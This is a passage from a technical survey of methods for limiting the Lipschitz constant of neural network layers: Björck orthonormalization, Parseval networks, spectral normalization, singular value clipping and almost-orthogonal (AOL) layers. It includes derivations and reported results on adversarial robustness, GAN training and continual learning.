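At β = ½ the rule becomes σ → (3σ − σ³)/2. This is the simplest form of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthonormal matrix closest to a given one, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, point out. The general algorithm sets Q = I − WᵀW and repeats

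W ← W(I + ½Q + ⅜Q² + …).

Stopping after ½Q gives the first-order version. Further terms make each round more accurate but add matrix multiplications.

The first-order iteration converges to one from any starting value σ between 0 and √3 (about 1.73). On that interval, the new value σ(3 − σ²)/2 is positive because 3 − σ² is positive, and it is at most one because the expression reaches its maximum of one at σ = 1. After the first round, every value is therefore above zero and at most one. Each later round adds σ(1 − σ²)/2, which is positive for any σ below one, so the values keep rising and their only possible limit is one.

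| Round | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.9999 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.0000 |

Small singular values grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round at first. Convergence is very fast near one, because a deviation of δ shrinks to about 1.5δ². A singular value of exactly zero stays at zero, so Luo and colleagues require a tall rectangular matrix to have full column rank. The rule can fail badly for singular values above √3. For example, a singular value of 3 becomes 9 after one round and 351 after two.

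Dividing the matrix by an upper bound on its norm before the first round prevents this. The division does not alter the final result, because it changes only the singular values, not the singular vectors. A loose bound slows convergence, however. If the bound is thirty times too large, the top singular value starts at 0.03 and needs about eight extra rounds to recover. Anil and colleagues suggest dividing by the spectral norm itself.

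Unlike Cisse and colleagues, they run the iteration on a weight matrix each time the network uses it and compute gradients through the result, so the training loss is always computed with a nearly orthonormal layer. Two or three rounds per use were enough during training, with fifteen or more at the end to tighten the constraint. One round on a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix took 0.02 seconds, and this time accumulates in a network with many wide layers.

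### How slowly the correction works in practice

Cisse and colleagues set β to 0.0003 in their CIFAR experiments, far below the ½ of the Björck iteration. With this value, the rule converges from any positive singular value below about 57, but slowly. When a singular value is near one, each correction multiplies its deviation from one by 1 − 2β, or 0.9994, so the deviation takes about 1,150 steps to halve. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, this is almost three passes through the data. A singular value of 0.2 would need about 7,700 steps, or twenty passes, to reach 0.9, while the Björck iteration needs five steps.

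Each ordinary update disturbs the weights again, so a singular value settles where the update and the correction balance, which is not necessarily at one. Anil and colleagues warn that Parseval matrices may be far from orthonormal, especially if training stops early, and they saw this in their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They still found the correction useful as a regularizer.

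Cisse and colleagues, by contrast, measured singular values close to one in their trained networks. The falling learning rate may explain the difference. In their CIFAR training it drops from 0.1 to 0.0008, which makes the ordinary updates 125 times smaller for the same gradient, while the correction does not shrink. The last 40 of the 200 passes use the lowest learning rate, and in that time the correction can halve the singular values' distance from one about thirteen times.

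Computing WWᵀW takes a lot of computation in wide dense layers, so Cisse and colleagues correct only a random subset of the rows at each step. They report that 30 per cent of the rows worked well for layers with 2,048 units. This reduces the computation for each correction to about 9 per cent of the full amount, but it also slows the correction, especially of the angles between rows. Each step adjusts the length of every row it selects, but it adjusts the angle between two rows only when it selects both. It selects a given row 30 per cent of the time and a given pair about 9 per cent of the time, so at the same β, errors in the angles take about eleven times as many steps to halve as they would with the full correction.

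### Convolutions and residual branches

For a convolution, Cisse and colleagues apply the correction to the reshaped kernel. To account for the overlap between patches, they divide the output by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel, so for a 3-by-3 kernel they divide by three.

If the rows are orthonormal, the layer's norm is then at most one, but it can be as low as a third, as it is for the kernel that copies its input. A Parseval convolution is therefore not an orthogonal layer, even when its reshaped kernel has orthonormal rows, and a stack of such layers can shrink signals considerably.

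Residual networks need a further change, because a block that adds its input x to φ(x) can have a constant of 2 even if φ has a constant of one. A wide residual network with 28 layers, the kind that Cisse and colleagues trained on CIFAR, has twelve such blocks, and their product bound is 2¹², or 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average,

α₁x + α₂φ(x), with α₁, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ = 1,

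whose constant is at most one.

The network learns the two weights. An ordinary update can break the conditions on them, so after each update the algorithm moves them to the nearest pair that satisfies both. It subtracts the same amount from each weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and chooses the amount so that the weights sum to one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.2. Weights of 1.3 and 0.1 become 1 and 0, which switches off the second branch for the time being.

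The final layer has neither constraint, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network depends on how large that layer grows. Ordinary weight decay limits this growth.

### Accuracy under attack

Cisse and colleagues tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. They measure the attack's strength by a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), equal to 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖) for an image x and a change δ. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. At an SNR of 40, ‖δ‖ is 1 per cent of ‖x‖, which shifts each pixel by roughly one of its 256 brightness levels. At an SNR of 33, ‖δ‖ is 2.2 per cent of ‖x‖.

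The next table shows the percentage accuracy of networks trained only on clean images. The plain networks used weight decay, batch normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

| Data | Network | No attack | SNR 50 | SNR 45 | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Orthogonality only | 95.82 | 91.85 | 88.56 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
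| CIFAR-10 | Orthogonality and convex weights | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Orthogonality only | 81.07 | 70.33 | 63.78 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | Orthogonality and convex weights | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |

The full method beat the plain network at every attack strength on both datasets. Its largest advantage was on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40, where it reached 55.41 per cent accuracy against the plain network's 44.62. It did not reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR images. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the gains under attack were about one percentage point or less, and clean accuracy fell slightly, from 98.38 to 98.13 per cent.

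Orthogonality without the convex weights helped against weak attacks but not strong ones. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, the network with orthogonality alone scored almost six points below the plain one, and on CIFAR-100 it also did slightly worse. The convex weights remove the possible doubling at every residual block, which may be why adding them helped. But the plain network has the same sums, so the doubling does not explain why orthogonality alone did worse. Cisse and colleagues did not test convex weights alone, so their experiments cannot separate the two contributions.

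They also combined the method with adversarial training, replacing half of each batch with attacked images. At a ratio of 33, adversarial training alone reached 84.87 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the combination reached 84.53. On CIFAR-100 the combination reached only 39.56 per cent, against 51.78 for adversarial training alone, but it did better by 2 to 6 points at the three weaker attack strengths. These comparisons somewhat favour adversarial training, because those networks trained on the same kind of attack that the test used.

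These results are limited evidence of robustness. The attack takes only one step, although Cisse and colleagues describe a stronger version that takes several smaller ones. The accuracy of 55 per cent against the one-step attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst change of the same size. The attack also limits the change to each pixel, while Parseval networks limit amplification in Euclidean length. Because the attack does not search for the most damaging Euclidean change, it tests the method's central claim only indirectly.

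The paper contains no certified radii. Computing them would have required the margin for each image, the norm of the unconstrained final layer and the actual norms of the hidden layers. Batch normalization would add further factors. Cisse and colleagues list it among the defaults for the plain networks but do not state whether the Parseval networks used it. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the method improved resistance to one weak attack, but the worst-case robustness of these networks remains unknown.

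### Later uses of the orthogonality penalty

Cisse and colleagues also found that Parseval networks needed fewer passes through the data to train and spread information over more dimensions. In the third hidden layer of a dense network trained with weight decay, 0.5 per cent of the 2,048 dimensions, or about ten, captured 99 per cent of the variation between images. This matches the number of classes. In the Parseval network, capturing the same share of the variation took 82 per cent of the dimensions.

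Both effects are attractive in continual learning, where one network learns a sequence of tasks. After several tasks, such a network often becomes slow to learn new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, applied the penalty to agents that learn by trial and error. They added

λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²

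to the loss for every layer except the last. This moves the singular values toward √s instead of one. Their default gives the rows a length of √2, so a layer that satisfies the constraint has a spectral norm of about 1.41. This would weaken a certificate, but certification was not their goal.

Their main benchmark contained twenty sequences of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a new task every million steps. They also used a grid maze whose goal kept moving, a simulated lunar lander, and a four-legged robot whose physical conditions changed. The penalty improved the agents in all four environments and helped more than the alternatives they tried, including layer normalization, pulling the weights back toward their initial values, and shrinking the weights while adding noise. The difference was clearest in the maze, where other agents often made no progress on a task. The penalty increased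 running time by 1.8 to 11.4 per cent.

Chung and colleagues then tested penalties on the lengths of the rows and on the angles between them separately. Penalizing only the lengths gave a small benefit, penalizing only the angles gave a larger one, and the full penalty worked best. Keeping rows from duplicating one another therefore seems to matter more here than limiting their size.

They also found that a strict limit could restrict the functions a network can learn, because a network whose layers all have orthonormal rows cannot change its output quickly as the input changes. To relax the limit, they multiplied each output of a constrained layer by a learned number. This improved the agents that used the penalty and harmed those without it. For certification, the product bound would have to include the norm of this scaling.

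*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses the same penalty with WᵀW for tall matrices and WWᵀ for wide ones. This choice lets the penalty reach zero for either shape but, as in Parseval networks, does not affect the gradient. *FIRE* (2026) replaces the ongoing penalty with a reinitialization that moves a weight matrix to the closest orthonormal one in a single operation, W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). This sets every nonzero singular value to one, the result that the Björck iteration approaches over repeated steps.

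Researchers disagree about whether the small singular values need this attention. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) penalizes only deviations of each layer's largest singular value from one, similar to Yoshida and Miyato's method. The paper reports better and more reliable learning than other approaches across several datasets and architectures. In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) object that controlling the largest value still allows the smallest ones to collapse. A new task may depend on the directions corresponding to these collapsed values, but the layer passes back very little gradient along them.

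To test this, Kastner and colleagues trained networks on MNIST from initial weights with some singular values equal and the rest about 100,000 times smaller, while holding the overall size of the weights constant. The fewer large singular values a network had, the more steps it took to fit the training images. Chung and colleagues had tried a milder version, starting agents with weights of low rank or large norm, and found that this did not always stop the agents from learning. The two results are compatible, since uneven singular values can slow learning without preventing it.

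## Capping the norm: spectral normalization, projection and singular value clipping

A hard cap, unlike a penalty, sets the limit on a layer's spectral norm in advance. Spectral normalization enforces the limit by dividing the whole weight matrix by a scalar each time the network uses the matrix. Projection also divides the whole matrix, but only after an update pushes the norm above the limit. Singular value clipping lowers only the singular values above the limit.

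Suppose a layer has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, and the cap is 1. Spectral normalization and projection both divide by 4, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.125. Clipping gives 1, 1 and 0.5, and orthogonalization gives 1, 1 and 1. The layer contributes a factor of 1 to the product bound in every case, because the bound uses only the largest singular value. But clipping preserves the length of an input along the second singular direction, while dividing by 4 shrinks it to a quarter.

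### Dividing in the forward pass

Miyato and colleagues store an unconstrained matrix W for each layer. At every training step, they estimate its spectral norm σ with one round of power iteration, run the network with W̄ = W/σ, and update W.

The gradient has to account for the fact that changing W also changes σ. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄, and let ⟨A, B⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries in two matrices. If W changes by a small matrix E, σ changes by ⟨uvᵀ, E⟩, where u and v are the singular vectors for the largest singular value. By the quotient rule, W̄ then changes by

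(1/σ) · (E − ⟨uvᵀ, E⟩W̄).

Taking the product of this change with G gives the change in the loss, (1/σ) · (⟨G, E⟩ − ⟨G, W̄⟩⟨uvᵀ, E⟩). The gradient with respect to W is therefore

(1/σ) · (G − μuvᵀ), with μ = ⟨G, W̄⟩.

The extra term, μuvᵀ, affects only the largest singular value. Its coefficient μ measures how the loss would change if the whole normalized matrix were scaled up. If scaling it up would lower the loss, μ is negative and the term pushes the largest singular value down. Miyato and colleagues describe the term as a penalty whose strength adapts to the data, whereas the spectral norm penalty has a fixed coefficient.

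In the example with singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, suppose G is −1 for each of the three normalized values, so the loss would fall equally if any of them grew. Then μ is −1.375, and the gradients for the stored values are 0.09, −0.25 and −0.25. A descent step lowers the 4 and raises the 1 and the 0.5. Raising the 4 would not increase its normalized value, because the division would cancel the change. If G stayed the same, repeated steps would eventually make all three values equal.

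Multiplying W by a positive number does not change W̄, so the gradient is always perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras' theorem, each plain gradient step increases the Frobenius norm of W. As the stored weights grow, the same learning rate changes the normalized matrix less and less. Weight decay slows this growth but does not directly affect what the layer computes.

### The image-generation experiments

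Miyato and colleagues developed the method for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient. If the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly, its output can become flat around the generated ones, leaving the generator no gradient to follow. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant makes this less likely.

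"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" measures image quality mainly by the inception score, which uses a pretrained classifier to rate how recognizable and varied the generated images are. With a plain convolutional discriminator, spectral normalization scored 7.42 on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.40 for an orthogonality penalty of the Parseval type and 6.68 for a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. On STL-10, the orthogonality penalty scored higher than spectral normalization, with 8.56 against 8.28. With residual networks, spectral normalization scored higher than the orthogonality penalty on both datasets, with 8.22 against 7.92 on CIFAR-10 and 9.10 against 8.72 on STL-10.

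Spectral normalization also worked across six optimizer settings, including high learning rates at which the gradient penalty failed. On ImageNet, training collapsed early with layer normalization or no normalization. Results with the orthogonality penalty stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while those with spectral normalization continued to improve. These experiments show that spectral normalization stabilizes training, but they do not measure robustness to adversarial changes.

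### Dividing after the update

Gouk and colleagues apply the cap to the stored weights themselves. After each ordinary update, they replace every weight matrix by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ),

where λ is the chosen limit. A matrix with a norm of at most λ stays as it is, and a larger one ends up with a norm of exactly λ. They use the same λ for every layer, so a plain network with d layers has a product bound of at most λᵈ.

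Gouk and colleagues aimed for better accuracy on new data. To test how λ affects what a network learns, they trained small networks on 1,000 points from the curve sin(x) + 0.2 cos(19x), a large slow wave with a small fast one on top. With the limit λ set to 1, the networks did not learn even the slow wave, although the sine function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They suspect that the optimization caused this failure. With higher limits the networks learned only the slow wave, and with still higher limits they learned both.

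The same pattern appeared when they trained VGG19, a convolutional network with nineteen weight layers, on CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy was low at λ = 2, rose with larger values and then fell as the network overfitted. They settled on λ = 4 for one of the VGG19 networks. That limit helped accuracy, but it allows a product bound of 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion, which is far too loose for certification.

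The table shows test accuracy on images, in per cent, with and without the spectral norm cap. The wide residual networks always used batch normalization.

| Data and network | Plain | Cap | Batch normalization | Batch normalization and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 88.39 | 88.98 | 90.45 | 93.25 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 56.14 | 57.51 | 64.17 | 70.19 |
| SVHN, VGG-style | 96.95 | 96.59 | 96.90 | 98.03 |
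| MNIST, small convolutional | 99.25 | 99.34 | 99.27 | 99.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 91.49 | 91.64 | 91.30 | 92.36 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | – | – | 95.33 | 95.64 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | – | – | 78.30 | 78.98 |
| SVHN, wide residual | – | – | 97.92 | 97.88 |

On its own, the cap changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Combined with batch normalization, it added 6 points for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and almost 3 on CIFAR-10, but less than one point in the residual networks.

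In these combined networks, Gouk and colleagues also capped the factor by which batch normalization multiplies each channel. Capping the weights alone would hardly restrict such a network, because batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the preceding weights.

Gouk and colleagues also tested small dense networks on ten tabular datasets. Capping the spectral norm alone made no statistically significant difference on any of them. Capping the largest row sum of absolute weights, the matrix norm that corresponds to measuring a change by its largest single entry, did better. With batch normalization, this version had the highest average accuracy on seven of the ten datasets. The row-sum norm is also quick to compute exactly, and they recommend it, or the equivalent norm based on column sums, to anyone who needs a guaranteed limit, although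 the guarantee then applies to a different measure of distance.

### Why clipping gives the nearest capped matrix

Gouk and colleagues describe the divided matrix as the closest one that satisfies the limit. This is true if we measure distance by the spectral norm of the difference. By the triangle inequality, any matrix with a norm of at most c is at least ‖W‖ − c away from W, and division achieves this minimum. Clipping also achieves it, as does orthogonalization in the example, where all three results are at a distance of 3 from the original matrix.

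The Frobenius norm distinguishes between them. Let U and V hold the singular vectors of W, so that UᵀWV is diagonal with the singular values σᵢ on the diagonal. Multiplying by U and V does not change Frobenius distances, so one can compare this diagonal matrix with B′ = UᵀBV. The squared distance is a sum over all entries, and dropping the entries off the diagonal can only reduce it:

‖W − B‖² ≥ Σ (σᵢ − B′ᵢᵢ)².

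No entry of B′ can exceed its spectral norm, which is at most c. Each σᵢ above the cap therefore contributes at least (σᵢ − c)² to the sum, and each σᵢ below it contributes at least zero. Clipping achieves all these minimums at once, so no capped matrix is closer to W. Division also changes the singular values that were already below the cap, which adds to the distance.

| Method | Singular values | Change in each | Frobenius distance |
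|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 | 3, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Orthogonalization | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0.5 | 3.04 |
| Division | 1, 0.25, 0.125 | 3, 0.75, 0.375 | 3.11 |

The choice of distance matters because ordinary gradient descent measures step size by the Frobenius norm. Projecting after each step reliably leads to the best solution of a convex problem only if the projection also uses the Frobenius norm to measure distance. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which division fails.

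The task is to maximize 2a + b for a diagonal matrix with entries a and b and a spectral norm of at most 1. The best solution is a = b = 1, and the gradient is always (2, 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, a step from (1, 0.5) gives (1.2, 0.6), and dividing by the norm, 1.2, returns it to (1, 0.5). Even from the best solution, a step and a division give (1, 0.92), and repeating them moves b down towards 0.5. Clipping the singular values at 1 instead turns (1.2, 0.6) into (1, 0.6) and reaches (1, 1) four steps later.

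Li and colleagues derive one remedy that keeps the division but changes the step by making all nonzero singular values of the gradient equal. In the example, a and b then grow by equal amounts, and b approaches 1. They did not use this remedy in their experiments. Muon, a recent optimizer, takes roughly this kind of step.

Dividing in the forward pass also avoids the trap. At (1, 0.5), the gradient through the division is (−0.5, 1), so the next step lowers the first stored value and raises the second until they are about equal. Li and colleagues found that dividing in the forward pass worked better in practice than dividing after each update.

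### What clipping costs

Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm requires only its largest singular value, while clipping requires every singular value above the cap and the corresponding singular vectors. The direct way to compute these is a full singular value decomposition, which is slow for large matrices, so Miyato and colleagues rejected clipping.

Newer methods replace the decomposition with matrix products, which GPUs compute quickly. They use Newton–Schulz iterations, a family that includes the Björck iteration, to approximate orth(A), the matrix A with every nonzero singular value set to one. For a matrix W with at least as many rows as columns and a cap of s, *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) uses the formulas

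P = ½(I + orth(WᵀW − s²I)) and clipped W = W − (W − s · orth(W))P.

The eigenvalues of WᵀW − s²I are σ² − s², which are positive when σ is above the cap s and negative when it is below. Orthogonalization turns them into 1 and −1, so P equals 1 in the directions above the cap and 0 in those below. The second formula then subtracts the excess, σ − s, only in the directions above the cap.

For singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 and a cap of 1, the eigenvalues are 15, 0 and −0.75, and P is 1, ½ and 0. The clipped values are 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, 1 − 0 × ½ = 1, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The middle value is correct even though P is ½, because the formula multiplies any error in P by the distance between σ and the cap. This helps because Newton–Schulz iterations are least accurate for singular values close to the cap. The result can still exceed the cap slightly, but dividing by a certified upper bound on the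 norm removes the excess.

Kastner and colleagues found that clipping by Newton–Schulz iterations performed worse than clipping by decomposition in their continual-learning experiments, and they attribute the difference to numerical error. They also point out that *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) used the iterative version at every training step, on transformers with up to 145 million parameters.

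That paper also defines a more general form of clipping that raises singular values below a lower limit and reduces those above an upper one. If both limits are one, the layer becomes orthogonal. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) describes an optimizer that applies this two-sided clipping to the weights after each update.

Convolutions are harder to clip. With circular padding, one can clip the small matrix at each frequency separately, but transforming the result back generally gives a kernel as large as the image. Setting the weights outside the original 3-by-3 window to zero restores the kernel's size, but the norm may then exceed the cap again. Sedghi, Gupta and Long's method therefore alternates between the two operations. To enforce the cap tightly, Li and colleagues ran 50 rounds after every 100 training steps. They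 dropped the method from a later experiment because it needed too much computation.

Division takes much less computation, although the amount depends on how accurately one estimates the norm. With ten rounds of power iteration per layer, Li and colleagues' larger network took 0.113 seconds per training step, compared with 0.041 without a cap. Gouk and colleagues used one round and estimate that training takes a few per cent longer.

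### Always dividing, or dividing only above the cap

The original form of spectral normalization always divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, so it enlarges matrices whose norm is below 1. A layer with singular values 0.5 and 0.25 becomes one with 1 and 0.5. Gouk and colleagues' rule leaves that layer unchanged under a cap of 1. Li and colleagues apply the same rule in the forward pass and call it one-sided spectral normalization.

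A layer whose norm is always 1 cannot reduce its contribution to the product bound. In a residual block, an inner branch made of such layers keeps the block's factor at 2, even if the branch adds almost nothing useful. With one-sided division, training can shrink the branch and bring the factor close to 1.

Dividing a very small matrix by its spectral norm σ also multiplies its gradient by 1/σ. If the stored matrix has a norm of 0.01, its gradient is a hundred times larger than at a norm of 1, while the matrix is a hundred times smaller. A single step at an ordinary learning rate can therefore change the normalized matrix completely.

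Miyato and colleagues also tried multiplying the normalized matrix by a learned number, which lets the layer shrink but also grow, so the cap no longer holds. They combined this version with the gradient penalty. The combination raised the inception score on CIFAR-10 from 6.68 to 7.20.

### How the caps go wrong in practice

Division enforces a cap accurately only if the estimate of the norm is accurate, and one round of power iteration per step can give an estimate that is too low. If the estimate for the example matrix is 3.2 instead of 4, the divided matrix has a norm of 1.25, and ten such layers have a product bound of 9.3. With one-sided division, a low estimate can prevent the division altogether. For example, if the limit is 4, a matrix with a norm of 4.3 and an estimate of 3.9 would be left unchanged.

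Gouk and colleagues trained a VGG19 network with one round of power iteration per step. When they later ran power iteration to convergence, some layers had norms above the limit of 4. In spectral normalization, outdated singular vectors also distort the gradient, because its extra term then acts on a direction the layer no longer stretches most.

For convolutions, even a fully converged estimate may be of the wrong norm. Miyato and colleagues divided each kernel by the norm of its reshaped matrix and concluded that the discriminator's Lipschitz constant was at most 1. Their plain discriminator has four convolutions with 3-by-3 kernels and three with 4-by-4 kernels that move two pixels at a time. Because the patches overlap, the norm of the convolution itself can be up to 3 for each 3-by-3 kernel and up to 2 for each 4-by-4 kernel. The guaranteed bound for the whole network is therefore 3⁴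 × 2³, or 648. Clipping the singular values of the reshaped kernels at 1 would guarantee only the same bound.

Even with the correct norm, division scales all the singular values by the same factor, so when the largest grows, the others shrink in the normalized matrix unless they grow in proportion. Clipping reduces only the singular values above the cap, so growth above it does not affect the other directions.

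Li and colleagues examined the second layer of a classifier trained with one-sided spectral normalization and found that many singular values had fallen close to zero. With clipping, most values started near 0.5 and some rose towards 1. They attribute the difference to the fact that dividing by the spectral norm does not project the weights onto the nearest matrix within the limit. But in these experiments they divided the weights in the forward pass and computed gradients through the division, so the trap in their two-entry example does not explain the result, and the cause remains uncertain.

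Small singular values can be harmless. In Miyato and colleagues' discriminators, the last convolution had 512 output channels but made substantial use of fewer than 100 directions. When they widened the network, image quality fell with the orthogonality penalty but not with spectral normalization. They suggest that the penalty forces the discriminator to use directions that would be better discarded. But in a deep classifier, repeated division can also weaken useful directions. If ten successive layers each shrink a signal to a quarter of its length, only about a millionth of the original length remains.

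## Rescaling columns to guarantee a cap without computing the norm

Power iteration underestimates the spectral norm, so dividing by its estimate can leave a layer above the cap. Prach and Lampert avoid the estimate in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. They use an explicit formula to compute a separate divisor for each column of the weight matrix. Dividing the columns by these numbers always gives a matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. They call such a layer an almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer.

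### The rule and its proof

The layer stores an unconstrained matrix P. Let M = PᵀP. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j of P, so the diagonal of M holds the squared lengths of the columns and the other entries measure how much pairs of columns overlap. Let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of M:

rᵢ = |Mᵢ₁| + |Mᵢ₂| + …

AOL divides column i of P by √rᵢ and uses the resulting matrix W in the forward pass. A column of zeros has rᵢ = 0 and stays at zero.

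The theorem is that ‖W‖ ≤ 1 for every P. To prove it, take any vector v of length one and set wᵢ = vᵢ/√rᵢ, or zero where rᵢ is zero. Then Wv = Pw, and with sums over all pairs i and j,

‖Wv‖² = Σ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σ |Mᵢⱼ| · |wᵢ| · |wⱼ| ≤ Σ |Mᵢⱼ| · ½(wᵢ² + wⱼ²).

The last step uses the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². Because M is symmetric, the wᵢ² and wⱼ² terms contribute equally, so the final sum is Σ rᵢwᵢ². By the definition of w, this is at most Σ vᵢ², which is 1.

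The formula is differentiable almost everywhere, so training can compute gradients through it and use any optimizer or loss.

### Two examples, and why unit-length columns are not enough

Let P have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so M has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the row sums are 2 and 3. AOL divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3. The result has singular values 1 and 0.41. Dividing the whole matrix by its norm, 1.62, gives 1 and 0.38, so in this case AOL reaches the cap and leaves the smaller singular value slightly larger.

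AOL does not always reach the cap. For example, three columns of length one in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have pairwise inner products of −½. Every row sum of absolute values is therefore 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and AOL divides every column by √2. This reduces the matrix's norm from 1.22 to 0.87, below the cap of 1. Ten layers like this would shrink a signal to less than a quarter of its length.

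The loss comes from the absolute values in the proof. With two columns, one can always choose the signs of w₁ and w₂ so that the off-diagonal terms are positive, and taking absolute values then changes nothing. In the example with three columns, every pair of entries of w would need opposite signs, which is impossible for three numbers. Rescaling the rows instead would avoid the loss in this example. The two rows are perpendicular, so applying the same rule to the transpose gives two singular values of exactly 1.

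A simpler method is to divide each column by √Mᵢᵢ, which gives it length one but ignores its overlaps with other columns. The table compares the singular values each method produces.

| Method | P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) | Three columns at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1.22 and 1.22 |
| Columns of length one | 1.31 and 0.54 | 1.22 and 1.22 |
| Division by the norm | 1 and 0.38 | 1 and 1 |
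| AOL | 1 and 0.41 | 0.87 and 0.87 |

Unit-length columns exceed the cap in both examples, and they do so whenever they are not all perpendicular. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared column lengths, which is m for m columns of length one. At most m singular values are nonzero, so the largest is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all m equal 1, which requires perpendicular columns. The norm is largest, at √m, when all the columns are identical. Rows of length one can also exceed the cap, as in the earlier example of 100 identical rows with a norm of 10. For 100 identical unit-length columns, every row sum of M is 100, so AOL divides each column by 10 and brings the norm down to 1.

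### Convolutions and the cost of the formula

The matrix of a convolution has one column for every pixel in every input channel. The column is the pattern of outputs that a single bright pixel in that channel produces. Two such patterns overlap only if their pixels are fewer than k positions apart in both directions, where k is the width of the kernel, and their inner product depends only on the two channels and the offset between the pixels. One divisor per input channel is therefore enough, and it can be computed from the kernel alone. Let K_ab(p) be the weight at position p between input channel a and output channel b. The weights that read input channel c are divided by √r_c, where

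r_c = Σₐ Σₛ | Σ_b Σₚ K_ab(p) · K_cb(p + s) |

and s runs over the (2k − 1)² possible offsets. Weights outside the kernel count as zero.

A layer with ordinary zero padding omits some of these outputs at the edge of the image. This is the same as computing a larger output and then cropping it, which cannot increase its norm, so the guarantee still holds. A similar proof covers circular padding.

The formula gives the right answer for both single-channel kernels for which the reshaped norm was wrong. For the 3-by-3 kernel with every entry 1/3, r is 9, so AOL divides the kernel by √r = 3, which reduces the norm with circular padding from 3 to 1. For the kernel that copies its input, r is 1, so AOL leaves the kernel unchanged.

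Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, estimates that the rescaling takes about c³k⁴ multiplications for a layer with c input channels, c output channels and a k-by-k kernel, whatever the image size. For 64 channels and a 3-by-3 kernel, that is 21 million, less than a fifth of the multiplications needed to pass one 56-by-56 image through the layer. The count grows with the cube of c, so it matters more in wide layers. With 512 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, it reaches 11 billion, over a third of the multiplications needed to pass a batch of 256 images through the layer.

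Prach's timings follow this pattern. The table shows how many passes through the CIFAR training images each method completed in two hours on one A100 GPU. The other three methods build orthogonal convolutions. Skew orthogonal convolution sums a power series of convolutions, Cayley layers invert a matrix at every frequency, and block orthogonal convolution assembles the kernel from small orthogonal matrices.

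| Method | 1–2 million weights | 4–8 million | 16–32 million | 64–128 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 837 | 763 | 367 | 83 |
| Skew orthogonal convolution | 371 | 336 | 201 | 77 |
| Cayley | 356 | 214 | 70 | 17 |
| Block orthogonal convolution | 127 | 125 | 94 | 24 |

AOL is more than twice as fast as skew orthogonal convolution in the smallest network but only 8 per cent faster in the largest. After training, one can compute W once and store it, so an AOL layer runs as fast as an ordinary one. Brau and colleagues note that skew orthogonal convolution does not allow this, because it has to sum its series again for every input.

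### Why trained layers end up nearly orthogonal

If the columns of P are perpendicular, M is diagonal and rᵢ is the squared length of column i. AOL then scales each column to length one, and all the singular values of W equal 1. If two columns are not perpendicular, rᵢ is larger than Mᵢᵢ for both, and the corresponding columns of W are shorter than one. The squared singular values of W add up to Σ Mᵢᵢ/rᵢ, which reaches the number of columns only when all the columns of P are perpendicular.

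Prach and Lampert argue that this is why training favours orthogonal columns. Overlapping columns reduce the range of the layer's outputs, which reduces the margins and so raises the loss. The argument is plausible but not a proof. In the two-column example, W has a norm of 1 despite the overlap, so the overlap would not hurt a network that needed only the most-stretched direction.

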